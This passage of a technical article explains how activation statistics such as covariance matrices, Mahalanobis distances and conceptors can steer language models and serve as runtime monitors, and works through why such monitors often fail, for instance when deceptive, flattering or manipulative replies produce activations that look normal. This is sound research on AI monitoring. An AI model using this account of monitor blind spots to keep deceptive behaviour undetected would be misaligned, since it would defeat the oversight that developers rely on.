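# Using the same activation statistics to steer a language model and to monitor it

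## Background: steering, monitoring and the shape of activations

Activation steering changes what a large language model does by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining it. Some steering methods first measure where the activations lie when the model behaves as its developers want, then move new activations into that region or keep them from leaving it. Because this measurement describes what is normal, it should also be useful for monitoring. An activation far outside the region may be a sign of trouble, and the same statistics could be used to detect it with almost no extra computation. Whether this works depends largely on what "outside" means, because people use the word for at least three different things.

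### Activations as a cloud of points

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation or internal state. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) write this vector as h, with one index for the layer and one for the token's position, and treat it as a point in a space of d dimensions.

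Suppose a developer runs the model on a thousand examples of wanted behaviour, called the reference set, and keeps one activation from each. These activations form a cloud of a thousand points, which can be summarised by its mean, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ. The mean is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix describes how the coordinates vary. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the variance of one coordinate, and an off-diagonal entry is positive when two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The mean and covariance describe an ellipsoid centred on μ that is long in directions where the activations vary a lot and short where they hardly vary. Nonzero off-diagonal entries tilt the ellipsoid relative to the coordinate axes.

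With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has almost 17 million entries, and a thousand examples leave more than three thousand directions with no measured spread. Developers therefore either project the activations into fewer dimensions first or use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one so that it has a reliable inverse.

The ellipsoid is a modelling choice, and real activation clouds may have other shapes. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes an ellipsoid in a proof about steering directions, and takes the assumption from earlier work on detecting unusual inputs. So steering research has already used a geometric assumption from monitoring research at least once.

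A cloud is also specific to one layer and one rule for picking tokens. Xenos and colleagues average over all the tokens of a prompt, while Bodin and colleagues use only the last one. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Distribution Steering* that activations at an answer token may follow a different distribution from those in the prompt. An ellipsoid measured at the ends of prompts may therefore poorly describe a model's activations two hundred tokens into its reply, where an alarm would often have to work.

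### Distance in units of spread

Ordinary distance from the mean ignores the shape of the cloud. The Mahalanobis distance takes it into account by measuring each direction against the normal spread in that direction:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of points is centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 along the horizontal axis, 1 along the vertical axis, and no correlation between them. Points A at (10, 0) and B at (0, 10) are both 10 units from the centre in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(10²/10²) = 1 and √(10²/1²) = 10. If the cloud is Gaussian, about 61% of points in the cloud have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, so A is ordinary. Only about 2 in 10²² have a larger one than B, so B is an extreme outlier.

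The example also shows a weakness of the method. A shift of three units counts for almost nothing horizontally and a great deal vertically, only because the reference set happened to vary more horizontally. The formula does not account for whether either shift affects what the model does.

The rule of thumb that three standard deviations is unusually far does not carry over to real models. Most points in a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution lie roughly √d standard deviations from the mean, so in 3,600 dimensions a normal state has a distance of about 60. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, report typical distances between 50 and 100. Developers have to use normal examples to determine which distances are large.

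### Adding a vector, or aiming for a region

The simplest form of steering, additive steering, replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. The vector is usually a difference of means. To steer refusal, for instance, Bodin and colleagues take the average activation on requests that received a refusal and subtract the average on requests that received a compliant answer. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying.

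*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes steering as shifting the cloud of activations without the behaviour along a straight line until its mean matches the mean of activations with the behaviour. At a fixed strength, every activation moves by the same amount, so one that starts close to the target can overshoot. Xenos and colleagues note that strong steering can move activations away from their natural distribution and spoil the text.

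Steering towards a region uses the shape of the target cloud of activations as well as its centre. Postmus and Abreu (*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, 2024) multiply the activation by a matrix that draws it towards an ellipsoid. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, 2026) use the same kind of matrix to keep several directions of a concept rather than one.

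Vogels and colleagues still steer by addition, but they use the ellipsoid to set the strength. At each steered layer and token, they choose the largest α that keeps the steered state within a set Mahalanobis distance of the wanted cloud. In the two-dimensional example, a limit of 2.45 encloses 95% of normal points. A state at (−40, 0) steered horizontally can therefore move 64.5 units, to (24.5, 0) on the far edge of the ellipse. If the line of travel misses the ellipse, the method uses the point of closest approach. If the line meets the ellipse, the steered state ends exactly on the boundary that a monitor with the same limit would use as its alarm threshold.

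### From a score to an alarm

A monitor that uses distances needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Vogels and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the distances in their data and treat anything beyond it as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the reference set. Feng and colleagues set a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of safe, familiar conversations.

Two rates describe how well the alarm works. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

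AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is in use, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a deployed monitor runs at one, usually a strict one. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared classifiers that read a model's activations with classifiers that read its text. One activation-based monitor and a fine-tuned text monitor had similar AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.995. The researchers set both thresholds on a calibration set to give 1% false positives. On the test set, the activation-based monitor caught 89.6% of unsafe responses and flagged 3.9% of safe ones, while the text monitor caught 92.8% and flagged 0.2%. The activation-based monitor's false positive rate was therefore about twenty times the text monitor's and almost four times the target. With a 5% target, it flagged 19% of safe responses.

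### Scores built from normal examples, and probes built from bad ones

An OOD score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, needs only normal examples. Feng and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the final-layer activations of safe conversations and score each new conversation by its distance from that Gaussian. In the older literature on image classifiers, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes such monitors as one-class classifiers, for use when no examples of unsafe data are available. Their main attraction is that a developer has some chance of catching a failure without having foreseen it.

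A probe is a small classifier that recognises one property from activations. Training it requires examples labelled as having or lacking that property. *GAVEL* (2026) defines this kind of monitor as a function from an activation to a label. In the linear case, the function is w·h + b, which gives the position of the activation h along one direction w. Guan and colleagues' activation-based monitors were probes built from responses with safety labels.

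A probe's output therefore indicates whether a state has more or less of the labelled property. Distance from the mean doesn't indicate which property is unusual or whether there is more or less of it. A state that is far from the mean because the conversation is in an unfamiliar language can have the same score as one that is far away because the model is about to deceive its user.

Probes can also miss risks that their labels left out. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, and shows that a sequence of calls can be unsafe even when no single message in it is harmful. The risk was readable in the model's internal states, but along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content, so a probe for harmful content would presumably miss most of it. An OOD score would detect it only if the reference set happened to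 vary little in that direction.

Unusually, developers who steer with a difference of means already have examples both with and without the behaviour, which they can use to train a probe. Vogels and colleagues use the steering vector itself as a classifier, and steer only at layers where its F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false detections) is above 0.7. A probe or classifier of this kind takes little extra work, as does the distance alarm, so the alarm is worth adding only if it catches something they miss.

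### Three meanings of "outside intended behaviour"

Aviation engineers distinguish between the things a runtime monitor can check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) separates checks on operating conditions, checks for inputs unlike the training data, and checks for anomalous model behaviour, which may use internal states or outputs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA draws slightly different distinctions, treating the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as separate monitoring targets.

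For a language model, "outside intended behaviour" can likewise mean an unusual input, such as a prompt unlike anything in the reference set; an unusual internal state, meaning an activation far from the measured region; or a bad action, such as a lie, a harmful tool call or a wrong answer. A covariance score measures only the internal state. Using it as an alarm for bad actions assumes that unusual internal states and bad actions occur together. They sometimes do, but each of the three can occur without the others.

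**An unusual input alone.** In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it had never seen. The classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal states for the two overlapped heavily, and feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The label "cat" is wrong for a dog, but if the classifier only had to tell animals from vehicles, that answer would do no harm and only the input would be unusual.

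More often, an unusual input produces an unusual state but no harm. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. A guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, flagged none of them. When the researchers combined it with a Mahalanobis score, the two together flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, which defines what counts as normal, reduced that to 7.6%.

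**An unusual internal state can occur alone**, with an ordinary input and a usable output. The landing-system paper describes a camera image that looks valid and yields a confident estimate, although the internal features the output normally relies on are missing. The paper tests for missing features rather than for how far the activations are from their usual region, and it recommends discarding the estimate. But the estimate could still be right. Steering provides a more direct example. When a model is given an everyday request for a recipe, a developer can add a vector strong enough to push the activations outside their usual region. This raises the risk of garbled text, but the reply may well be a usable recipe.

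**A bad action alone** is the case that matters most for safety. Feng and colleagues paired ordinary prompts with replies that flattered the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, or that tried to control what the user did. When they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, these conversations lay on the same line as familiar ones, and adding the Mahalanobis score helped less on them than on conversations far from the line. A plot of a few directions can hide distance in the others, and the activations came from a guard model reading the conversation, not from the model that wrote the reply. Even so, the example shows how a reply can be plainly bad while the activations a monitor measures look close to normal.

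Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because there a bad action is a wrong label. Guérin and colleagues' example classifier mislabelled about 6% of unaltered test images, and it still labelled about 80% correctly after the images were made much brighter. Because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. The median share of errors stopped was below 93% when the outside images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, and it was lower still when the images were altered or deliberately deceptive. A better distance formula would not catch the remaining errors, because the simulated detector already made no mistakes about which images were outside the training distribution.

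## What the algebra shows: a steering matrix is also a distance score

Of the tools for steering towards a measured region, the conceptor is most closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. A conceptor is the matrix by which Postmus and Abreu multiply activations to steer a model. A developer who has computed one can get a distance score from it with a single subtraction. The score has serious defects as an alarm, most of which follow from the same few lines of algebra.

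### Where the conceptor comes from

Conceptors are older than large language models. Herbert Jaeger developed them for recurrent networks, in which the state at each step feeds into the next, in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014). He fed a network of about a hundred neurons several patterns, such as a sine wave, and recorded the network's states. Each pattern produced a cloud of states with its own shape. He then recomputed the network's connections so that it could generate the patterns without input. When it ran freely, the network behaved unpredictably because nothing selected one pattern. When he multiplied the state at every step by a matrix computed from one pattern's cloud, the network reproduced that pattern.

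That matrix is the conceptor, C. Computing it starts from the correlation matrix R, which is the average of hhᵀ over the reference set, with the mean not subtracted. Jaeger defines C as the matrix that minimises

average of ‖h − Ch‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, and α is a setting he calls the aperture. The first term is smallest when C leaves the reference states unchanged, and the second when C is zero. Writing λ for α⁻² and I for the identity matrix, the solution is

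C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

The formula is easier to understand one direction at a time. The eigenvectors of R are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the eigenvalue r of each one is the average squared activation along it. C has the same eigenvectors. If C multiplies the component along one of them by a gain g, that direction contributes r(1 − g)² + λg² to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = r/(r + λ). C therefore leaves the component almost unchanged when r is far above λ, halves it when r = λ, and nearly removes it when r is far below λ.

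A large aperture means a small λ and a conceptor close to the identity matrix. The name comes from photography, where the light that reaches a camera's film grows with the square of the lens opening. Similarly, changing the aperture from 1 to α has the same effect as multiplying every state by α, which multiplies its energy (its squared length) by α². Jaeger (2017), in *Using Conceptors to Manage Neural Long-Term Memories for Temporal Patterns*, also interprets λ as the variance of the noise in a closely related network trained to clean up noisy states. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much variation to treat as noise, which matters a great deal when the matrix is used to detect anomalies.

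### From steering matrix to distance

The identity matrix can be written as (R + λI)(R + λI)⁻¹. Subtracting C from it gives

I − C = (R + λI)(R + λI)⁻¹ − R(R + λI)⁻¹

I − C = [(R + λI) − R](R + λI)⁻¹

I − C = λ(R + λI)⁻¹

Multiplying by an activation h on both sides turns this into a score:

hᵀ(I − C)h = λ hᵀ(R + λI)⁻¹h

The right-hand side has the form of the squared Mahalanobis distance, (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), except that it measures from the origin instead of the mean, uses R instead of Σ, and adds λI before inverting. The λ in front multiplies every score equally, so it does not affect which activations score highest.

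The left-hand side equals ‖h‖² − hᵀCh, the activation's energy minus the part that fits the conceptor. Along a direction with gain g, it is 1 − g times the activation's energy. It is easy to confuse with ‖h − Ch‖², the squared length of the change that steering makes, which is (1 − g)² times that energy. At a gain of 0.8, these factors are 0.2 and 0.04. Jaeger uses the second quantity to measure how strongly a conceptor dampens a network, but only the first is a Mahalanobis distance.

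Computing C also gives the average score over the reference set, which serves as a baseline. This average is the sum of λr/(r + λ) over all directions, or λ times the trace of C (the sum of its gains). It is also the minimum value of the expression that defines C, because substituting the best gain into r(1 − g)² + λg² gives the same λr/(r + λ) for each direction.

The score adds little computation to steering. Multiplying a 4,096-dimensional activation by C takes almost 17 million multiplications. A developer who already has Ch needs only two more dot products for the score, or about 8,000 multiplications. However, Postmus and Abreu point out that developers can merge the conceptor into the weight matrices that come after it, so that steering adds no computation at run time. A model with merged matrices never computes Ch separately, so the score would require computing it as an extra step.

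### What Jaeger did with it

Jaeger used conceptors for classification from the start, and half of his classifier was this distance score. He tested it on recordings of nine Japanese men pronouncing the same two vowels. He passed each recording through a ten-neuron network, combined the inputs and the network's responses into a vector z of 88 numbers, and computed each speaker's conceptor C from 30 training recordings. To measure how well a new recording fitted a speaker, he computed zᵀCz with that speaker's conceptor.

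He also computed a second kind of evidence, using versions of the logical operations OR and NOT defined for conceptors. The OR of two conceptors is the conceptor of their combined data (their correlation matrices added together), and the NOT of C is I − C. For each speaker, he took the OR of the other eight speakers' conceptors and then its NOT. The resulting score, zᵀ(I − C)z with C fitted to the other eight, is the regularised distance of the recording from those eight speakers' data. It should be largest for the man who is speaking, because only his score uses a C fitted without his recordings.

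The distance was more informative than the fit. Averaged over 50 randomly created networks, the fit alone misclassified 8.5 of the 370 test recordings, the distance alone misclassified 5.9, and the two together misclassified 4.9. A regularised linear classifier trained on the same vectors made 5.1 errors. Adding the test recording to each candidate's data before scoring it reduced the combined method's errors to 3.4.

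But this was a choice between nine known speakers, and every test recording came from one of them. An alarm has to recognise when a recording comes from none of them. Jaeger suggested adding an "other" class whose conceptor is the NOT of all the known ones combined, but wrote that he had not tried it. The evidence for that class would be exactly the removed energy, measured against all the known classes together. The closest he came was a memory experiment in which he loaded patterns into a network one at a time and stored only the part of each new conceptor that the earlier ones did not cover. When he loaded the first three patterns again, they took up no extra space. This is a kind of novelty detection, but it works on whole patterns that each produce many states, while a runtime alarm has to judge one state at a time.

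### An aperture that suits steering can ruin the alarm

Suppose activations have only three directions, with a mean of zero and variances of 400, 4 and 0.04. These variances are invented, but the eigenvalues in Jaeger's sine-wave example also fell off steeply. An anomaly shifts an activation by 2 in the third direction. The normal standard deviation there is 0.2, so the shift is ten standard deviations, and a useful alarm should catch it.

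At λ = 100 (an aperture of 0.1), the first direction contributes an average of 80 to a benign activation's score, the second 3.8 and the third 0.04, for a total of about 84. The anomaly adds about 4. If the activations are Gaussian, benign scores have a standard deviation of about 113, so the extra 4 is too small to notice. At λ = 0.01 (an aperture of 10), the average benign score is about 0.028 and the anomaly adds 0.8, which is almost 29 times that average and about 35 standard deviations of the benign scores.

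| Aperture α | λ | Gains in the three directions | Average benign score | Added by the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.5, 0.01, 0.0001 | 204 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.8, 0.04, 0.0004 | 84 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.998, 0.8, 0.04 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99998, 0.998, 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.8 |

This happens because the covariance hardly affects the score at λ = 100. The score includes 96% of the energy in the second direction and more than 99.9% of the energy in the third, although their normal variances differ by a factor of 100. It is therefore close to the squared length of the activation, with less weight on the first direction. The anomaly is short, and it is extreme only relative to the normal spread, which the score barely reflects.

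In the same example, multiplying by the conceptor barely steers at an aperture of 10, where detection works well, because the conceptor leaves the first two directions almost unchanged and keeps 80% of the third. At an aperture of 0.1, it changes the activation greatly but also shrinks the anomaly from 2 to less than 0.001. A monitor therefore has to read the activation before the conceptor changes it.

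The first steering experiments on language models worked best with small apertures. Postmus and Abreu name 0.1 as the best value across their experiments in their conclusion. Their appendix lists 0.05 as the best value for every task on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and for most tasks on the larger GPT-NeoX. They tried no value above 0.1. In the invented example, 0.05 would be even worse for detection.

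These values do not carry over between models, because λ has the units of a squared activation and matters only relative to the eigenvalues of R. Jaeger's neurons had values between −1 and 1, and he used apertures of about 25 to recognise speakers and between 630 and 1,000 to reproduce chaotic signals. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues searched apertures from 0.001 to 10 on newer models and used 5 in one of their tests on political leaning. An aperture of 0.1 may therefore be harmless for detection in a model with much larger activations. A developer has to compare λ with the measured eigenvalues, particularly in directions where an anomaly might appear.

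Steering and monitoring don't have to use the same aperture, though. Since R = λC(I − C)⁻¹, a developer who has kept only the steering matrix and its aperture can recover R and recompute the conceptor at any other aperture. For a single direction, multiplying the aperture by γ changes the gain from g to g/(g + γ⁻²(1 − g)). In the example, raising the aperture from 0.1 to 10 (γ = 100) raises the third gain from 0.0004 to 0.8. This requires high precision, because a gain of 0.99998 rounds to 1 in the 16-bit formats in which language models often run, and the score for that direction is then zero. Storing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of R is safer, and the same projections can then be used for both apertures.

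Jaeger already expected control and recognition to need different methods for choosing the aperture. For generating patterns, he picked the value at which the conceptor dampened the running network least. For passive classification, he suggested the value at which the size of C is most sensitive to a change in aperture. This second rule needs no trial runs, and it worked well on the speakers. The apertures it chose gave 3.4 errors, compared with 3.0 for the best found by manual search. But the rule depends only on the eigenvalues of the normal data. In the three-direction example, this sensitivity has almost equally high peaks near λ = 200, 2 and 0.02, and choosing the first would miss the anomaly completely.

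### Distance from the wrong point

Another problem remains at every aperture because R is computed without subtracting the mean. Jaeger's 2017 article describes the resulting conceptor as an ellipsoid centred on the origin. An activation of all zeros therefore scores zero, the lowest possible value, whatever the reference set contains. If a software fault wiped out a layer's activations, they would score as perfectly normal. The score is also the same for h and −h, and halving an activation always divides its score by four.

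This matters because language model activations, as Postmus and Abreu note, tend to be offset from the origin in a consistent direction. The correlation matrix, R = Σ + μμᵀ, combines this offset with the variation around the mean. Suppose a single direction has a mean of 100 and a variance of 1, so that r = 10,001, and λ is small. An activation of 150 is 50 standard deviations from the mean, yet it scores only 2.25 times as much as the average reference example. An activation of 50 is equally far from the mean but scores a quarter of the average. Along the direction of the mean, the uncentred score is therefore nearly useless, and between zero and the mean it falls as activations get further from the mean.

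Subtracting the reference mean first fixes this. The same derivation, with h − μ in place of h and Σ in place of R, gives λ(h − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(h − μ), a centred and regularised distance. A developer who has stored μ and R can recover Σ as R − μμᵀ, so the same statistics still work for both steering and monitoring. However, the same matrix works for both only if the steering is centred too. A centred conceptor has to act on h − μ and then add μ back, which pulls activations towards the mean instead of towards zero.

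Postmus and Abreu tested a centred conceptor, but with a different centre. They subtracted the average activation over 200 passages of general text, computed R around that average, and added it back after steering. This removes the common offset. However, the resulting distance is measured from the general-text average, so an activation at that average would score as a perfect example of whichever task the conceptor represents.

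### Normal compared with what?

Centring helps only if the reference set contains the behaviour that should count as normal, and a developer who only wants to steer has little reason to collect such a set. Postmus and Abreu used 100 prompts for each task. Each antonym prompt lists nine words with their opposites, then a tenth word followed by a colon, and they recorded the activation at that colon. The resulting conceptor describes the ends of antonym lists, which suits steering because the aim is to make the model produce an antonym. An alarm built on the same numbers would probably go off when someone asked for a recipe or help with a contract, because little ordinary traffic resembles the end of an antonym list.

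A steering set can also be too broad in the direction that separates the two poles of a concept. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues build each conceptor from both poles, such as 100 positive and 100 negative sentences for sentiment. If the two groups have means of m + δ and m − δ, pooling them adds δδᵀ to the correlation matrix. This gives the direction from one pole to the other a large eigenvalue, a gain close to 1 and hardly any weight in the score. The researchers measured something close to this in the two Gemma models they studied, where the ten strongest directions of the pooled sentiment activations captured at least 95% of the difference between the poles, compared with about 10% for the ten strongest directions from either pole alone. The effect was weaker for political leaning, and in a third model, Qwen.

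Pooling examples from both poles of a concept helps with steering because the conceptor then keeps the whole concept, but the same conceptor cannot tell the poles apart when used as an alarm. If a developer pooled honest and deceptive replies to make an "honesty conceptor", deception would fall inside the normal region, and a shift from honesty to deception would be among the changes that raise the distance score least. A reference set of only honest replies leaves a chance of detecting the shift, because most of the difference then lies outside the directions in which normal activations vary most.

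An alarm needs a large and varied set of acceptable behaviour, covering the topics, languages and lengths that users will bring. If the set is narrower, one option is to compare two distances. Researchers who work on image classifiers often use the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the nearest known class minus the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. An image that is odd in a way unrelated to the classes is far from both, so the subtraction cancels much of the oddness. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025), the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.589 for the ordinary distance, on a classifier of 100 kinds of object tested on outside images that resembled the training images. On a classifier of 1,000 kinds, the gain was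 only from 0.790 to 0.800. The equivalent for steering would be a second matrix fitted to general traffic, which would still require collecting a broad sample.

### A few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions

Even a perfectly chosen reference set can be too small. Two hundred activations span at most 200 of the 4,096 directions, so R has no measured variation in at least 3,896 of them.

In those directions the conceptor's gain is zero, so the score counts all of an activation's energy. This doesn't affect the reference examples, which by construction have no component there, but new activations generally do. Suppose, again with an invented number, that benign activations have a variance of 0.01 in each unmeasured direction. Over 3,896 directions, that adds up to about 39. At λ = 0.01, the average reference example scores at most 0.01 × 200 = 2. A new, ordinary activation would therefore score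 about twenty times as much as the average reference example, only because it wasn't in the reference set.

The reference scores are also misleading because each example helped to shape R, which lowered that example's own score. With n examples, none can score more than λn, however strange it is. A threshold taken from these scores would therefore be far too low and would flag nearly everything. Developers have to set the threshold on benign examples that they kept out of the estimate of R.

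Results in the steering literature suggest that samples of this size are a real constraint. The trace of a conceptor is the sum of its gains, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treat it as the effective number of directions that a concept occupies. With 200 sentences, the trace cannot exceed 200. At an aperture of 10, it was between 196 and 199 for all three concepts on the Gemma models, and between 188 and 194 on Qwen. The researchers interpret the small differences between sentiment, political leaning and depression as differences in complexity. But a trace this close to its maximum mostly reflects the number of sentences, and 400 sentences would probably have given a much larger one. Such a conceptor is close to a plain projection onto the space that the sample happened to span.

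The problem shrinks only slowly as the number of examples grows past the number of dimensions. If all 4,096 directions had a true variance of 1, a Gaussian sample of 8,192 activations would still produce estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to random matrix theory. Inverting the matrix would give the worst-estimated direction almost twelve times its proper weight. Using every token of a conversation yields more vectors, but those from neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so they improve the estimate less than the same number of independent examples would.

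Principal component analysis, or PCA, reduces the number of directions instead. It keeps the k directions with the most variance and drops the others. With k = 50, two hundred examples give four per direction, which makes the estimate much more reliable, but anything in the dropped directions is ignored. In the three-direction example, keeping the top two would remove the anomaly. A developer can partly compensate by recording the energy outside the retained directions as a second score, although that score weights all the dropped directions equally.

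Shrinkage keeps every direction and adjusts the covariance estimate. A common form replaces R with (1 − ρ)R + ρτI, where τ is the average variance and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of shrinkage. Dividing by 1 − ρ gives R + λI, with λ = ρτ/(1 − ρ), which is the matrix inside the conceptor. The aperture therefore also sets the amount of shrinkage. In the worked example, where τ is about 135, an aperture of 0.1 corresponds to shrinking by 43% and an aperture of 10 to shrinking by less than 0.01%. Someone who tunes the aperture for steering is also choosing how much to trust the covariance estimate, probably without meaning to. Shrinkage cannot recover unmeasured variances. It assigns the same value, λ, to all 3,896 unmeasured directions, although some of them will vary much more than others.

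Image classifiers show how these choices affect detection, although their features may behave differently from a language model's activations. Linderman and colleagues compared separate covariance matrices for each class with one matrix shared by all classes. They shrank the separate matrices towards the shared average by an amount learned from the data. With ten classes, 5,000 training images per class and 512 features, the separate matrices were slightly better at detecting outside images that resembled the training images, with an AUROC of 0.906 against 0.898. With 1,000 classes, at most 1,300 images per class and 768 features, they were much worse, at 0.707 against 0.793. The researchers concluded that the separate matrices had overfitted despite the shrinkage.

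Estimating only one variance per feature for each class, and ignoring the correlations between features, raised the AUROC to 0.806 on those images. On outside images that differed more obviously from the training set, the same simplification scored 0.909, below the shared matrix's 0.927. When the researchers used PCA to vary the number of features, the separate full matrices stopped improving at about 128 features. All of these estimates had more examples per dimension than a steering set of 200 prompts provides for a 4,096-dimensional activation.

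## Steering experiments that use a measured region

Steering towards a measured region often works despite these estimation problems, even with only a few hundred reference examples. If researchers move an activation into the region and the model behaves like the reference examples, the region captures at least part of what produces the behaviour. A distance alarm also requires activations from unwanted behaviour to lie outside the region, and steering results provide only indirect evidence about that.

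### The largest permitted step

In-Distribution Steering, by Vogels and colleagues, is the clearest case because it steers with a Mahalanobis distance. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt and split the prompts into two groups by whether the model shows the target behaviour without steering. They subtract one group's mean activation from the other's to get a difference-of-means vector, v. They then run PCA on both groups together and keep enough directions to cover 40% of the variance. In this smaller space they compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the target group alone, and the 95th-percentile limit ε.

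For a new activation h, the squared distance after a step of size α is a quadratic in α. The steered state is on the edge of the region when

aα² + bα + c = 0

where a = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, b = 2vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) and c = d(h)² − ε². If b² − 4ac is not negative, the line of travel meets the ellipsoid, and the method takes the larger root, α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac))/2a. If it is negative, the line misses, and the method takes α = −b/2a, the point of closest approach.

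Suppose the region has two uncorrelated dimensions, a mean of zero, variances of 4 and 1, and a limit of 6 on squared distance, which encloses about 95% of a Gaussian distribution. The steering vector is (2, 0). For a state at (−8, 1), a = 1, b = −8 and c = 11, so the step is (8 + √20)/2, or about 6.24. The state lands at (4.47, 1), where the squared distance is 4.47²/4 + 1² = 6, on the edge of the region. For a state at (−8, 3), c = 19 and b² − 4ac = −12. The step is 4, and the state lands at (0, 3), which is still outside the region because the squared distance there is 9, the lowest this steering vector can reach.

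The rule also moves states that need no steering. For example, it uses a step of 2.45 to move a state at the mean, (0, 0), to the edge at (4.9, 0).

The limit covers only the directions that PCA keeps. If part of v lies outside them, the method still moves the activation along that part, but the movement doesn't count toward the limit. Keeping more directions would close this gap, but it can make steering worse. When Vogels and colleagues varied the share of variance kept on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, steering worked best and most consistently between 30% and 42%, which leaves more than half of the variance unchecked. They attribute the decline above that range to unreliable distances in many dimensions.

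### A warning the method computes and does not report

When the line misses the region, no amount of steering along v can make the state normal. The method uses this result to choose a step and then continues generating text. Vogels and colleagues don't report how often the line missed the region.

Turning it into an alarm would take almost no extra computation, because every term in the smallest squared distance on the line, ε² − (b² − 4ac)/4a, is already in memory. In the example, this squared distance is 6 + 12/4 = 9. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses a comparable score to control steering. It ranks each prompt's score among those of a held-out reference set, weakens steering once the rank passes a threshold, and turns steering off when the score exceeds every reference score.

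However, this warning doesn't change when the original state moves along v, because it is the smallest distance over all possible steps. States at (−8, 3) and (−800, 3) both leave a remainder of 9. If v runs from deceptive to honest replies, the remainder measures everything unusual about a state, such as its topic or language, except how far the state lies towards the deceptive end. To monitor the behaviour being steered, a developer would also need the state's position along v, which is the output of a simple probe.

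### Results on six models

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six open models with one to nine billion parameters. Seven datasets required a single-token answer. They included exam questions, spam detection and multiple-choice tests of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The measure is the share of wrong or unwanted answers that steering corrects. If steering makes the answers worse overall, the measure is instead the share of good answers lost, written as a negative number.

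The main comparison method was MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which uses only an activation's position along v and steers when that position is below a calibrated threshold. Comparing it with In-Distribution Steering is a rough test of whether the ellipsoid improves on using the line alone. The average rank across the single-token tasks was 1.67 for In-Distribution Steering, 1.93 for MERA, and 2.52 or worse for fixed-strength addition. In-Distribution Steering had the best average on five of the six models. MERA had a better average on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.34 to 0.29, and ranked better on the MMLU exam questions and on refusal.

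The most informative failure is on the exam questions, where the target region comes from prompts that the model answers correctly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, steering into this region, or as near to it as the line allowed, reduced the number of correct answers by 49%. MERA did about as badly, while fixed-strength addition slightly improved the score. A state can evidently move towards the region without the answer becoming correct, presumably because the region reflects which questions are easy more than what their answers are.

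The ellipsoid helped more when the models wrote longer replies. On a task that steered them to comply with harmful requests, MERA often produced garbled text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how implausible it is to a language model, reached 27.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. On Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average steering strength was more than twice that of In-Distribution Steering. But MERA's threshold came from the spam dataset, so poor calibration may explain some of these failures. Plain addition at a strength of 1 gave more plausible text than In-Distribution Steering on all six models in this task, and slightly better compliance on the three smallest. MERA ranked first for open-ended hallucination.

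Vogels and colleagues found that a limit somewhat looser than the 95% boundary slightly improved steering, although that comparison measured behaviour and not the quality of the text. Crossing a real edge in the model's computation should do noticeable damage, so the boundary seems to be a sensible limit on steering strength whose exact value doesn't matter much.

### Steering with the whole matrix

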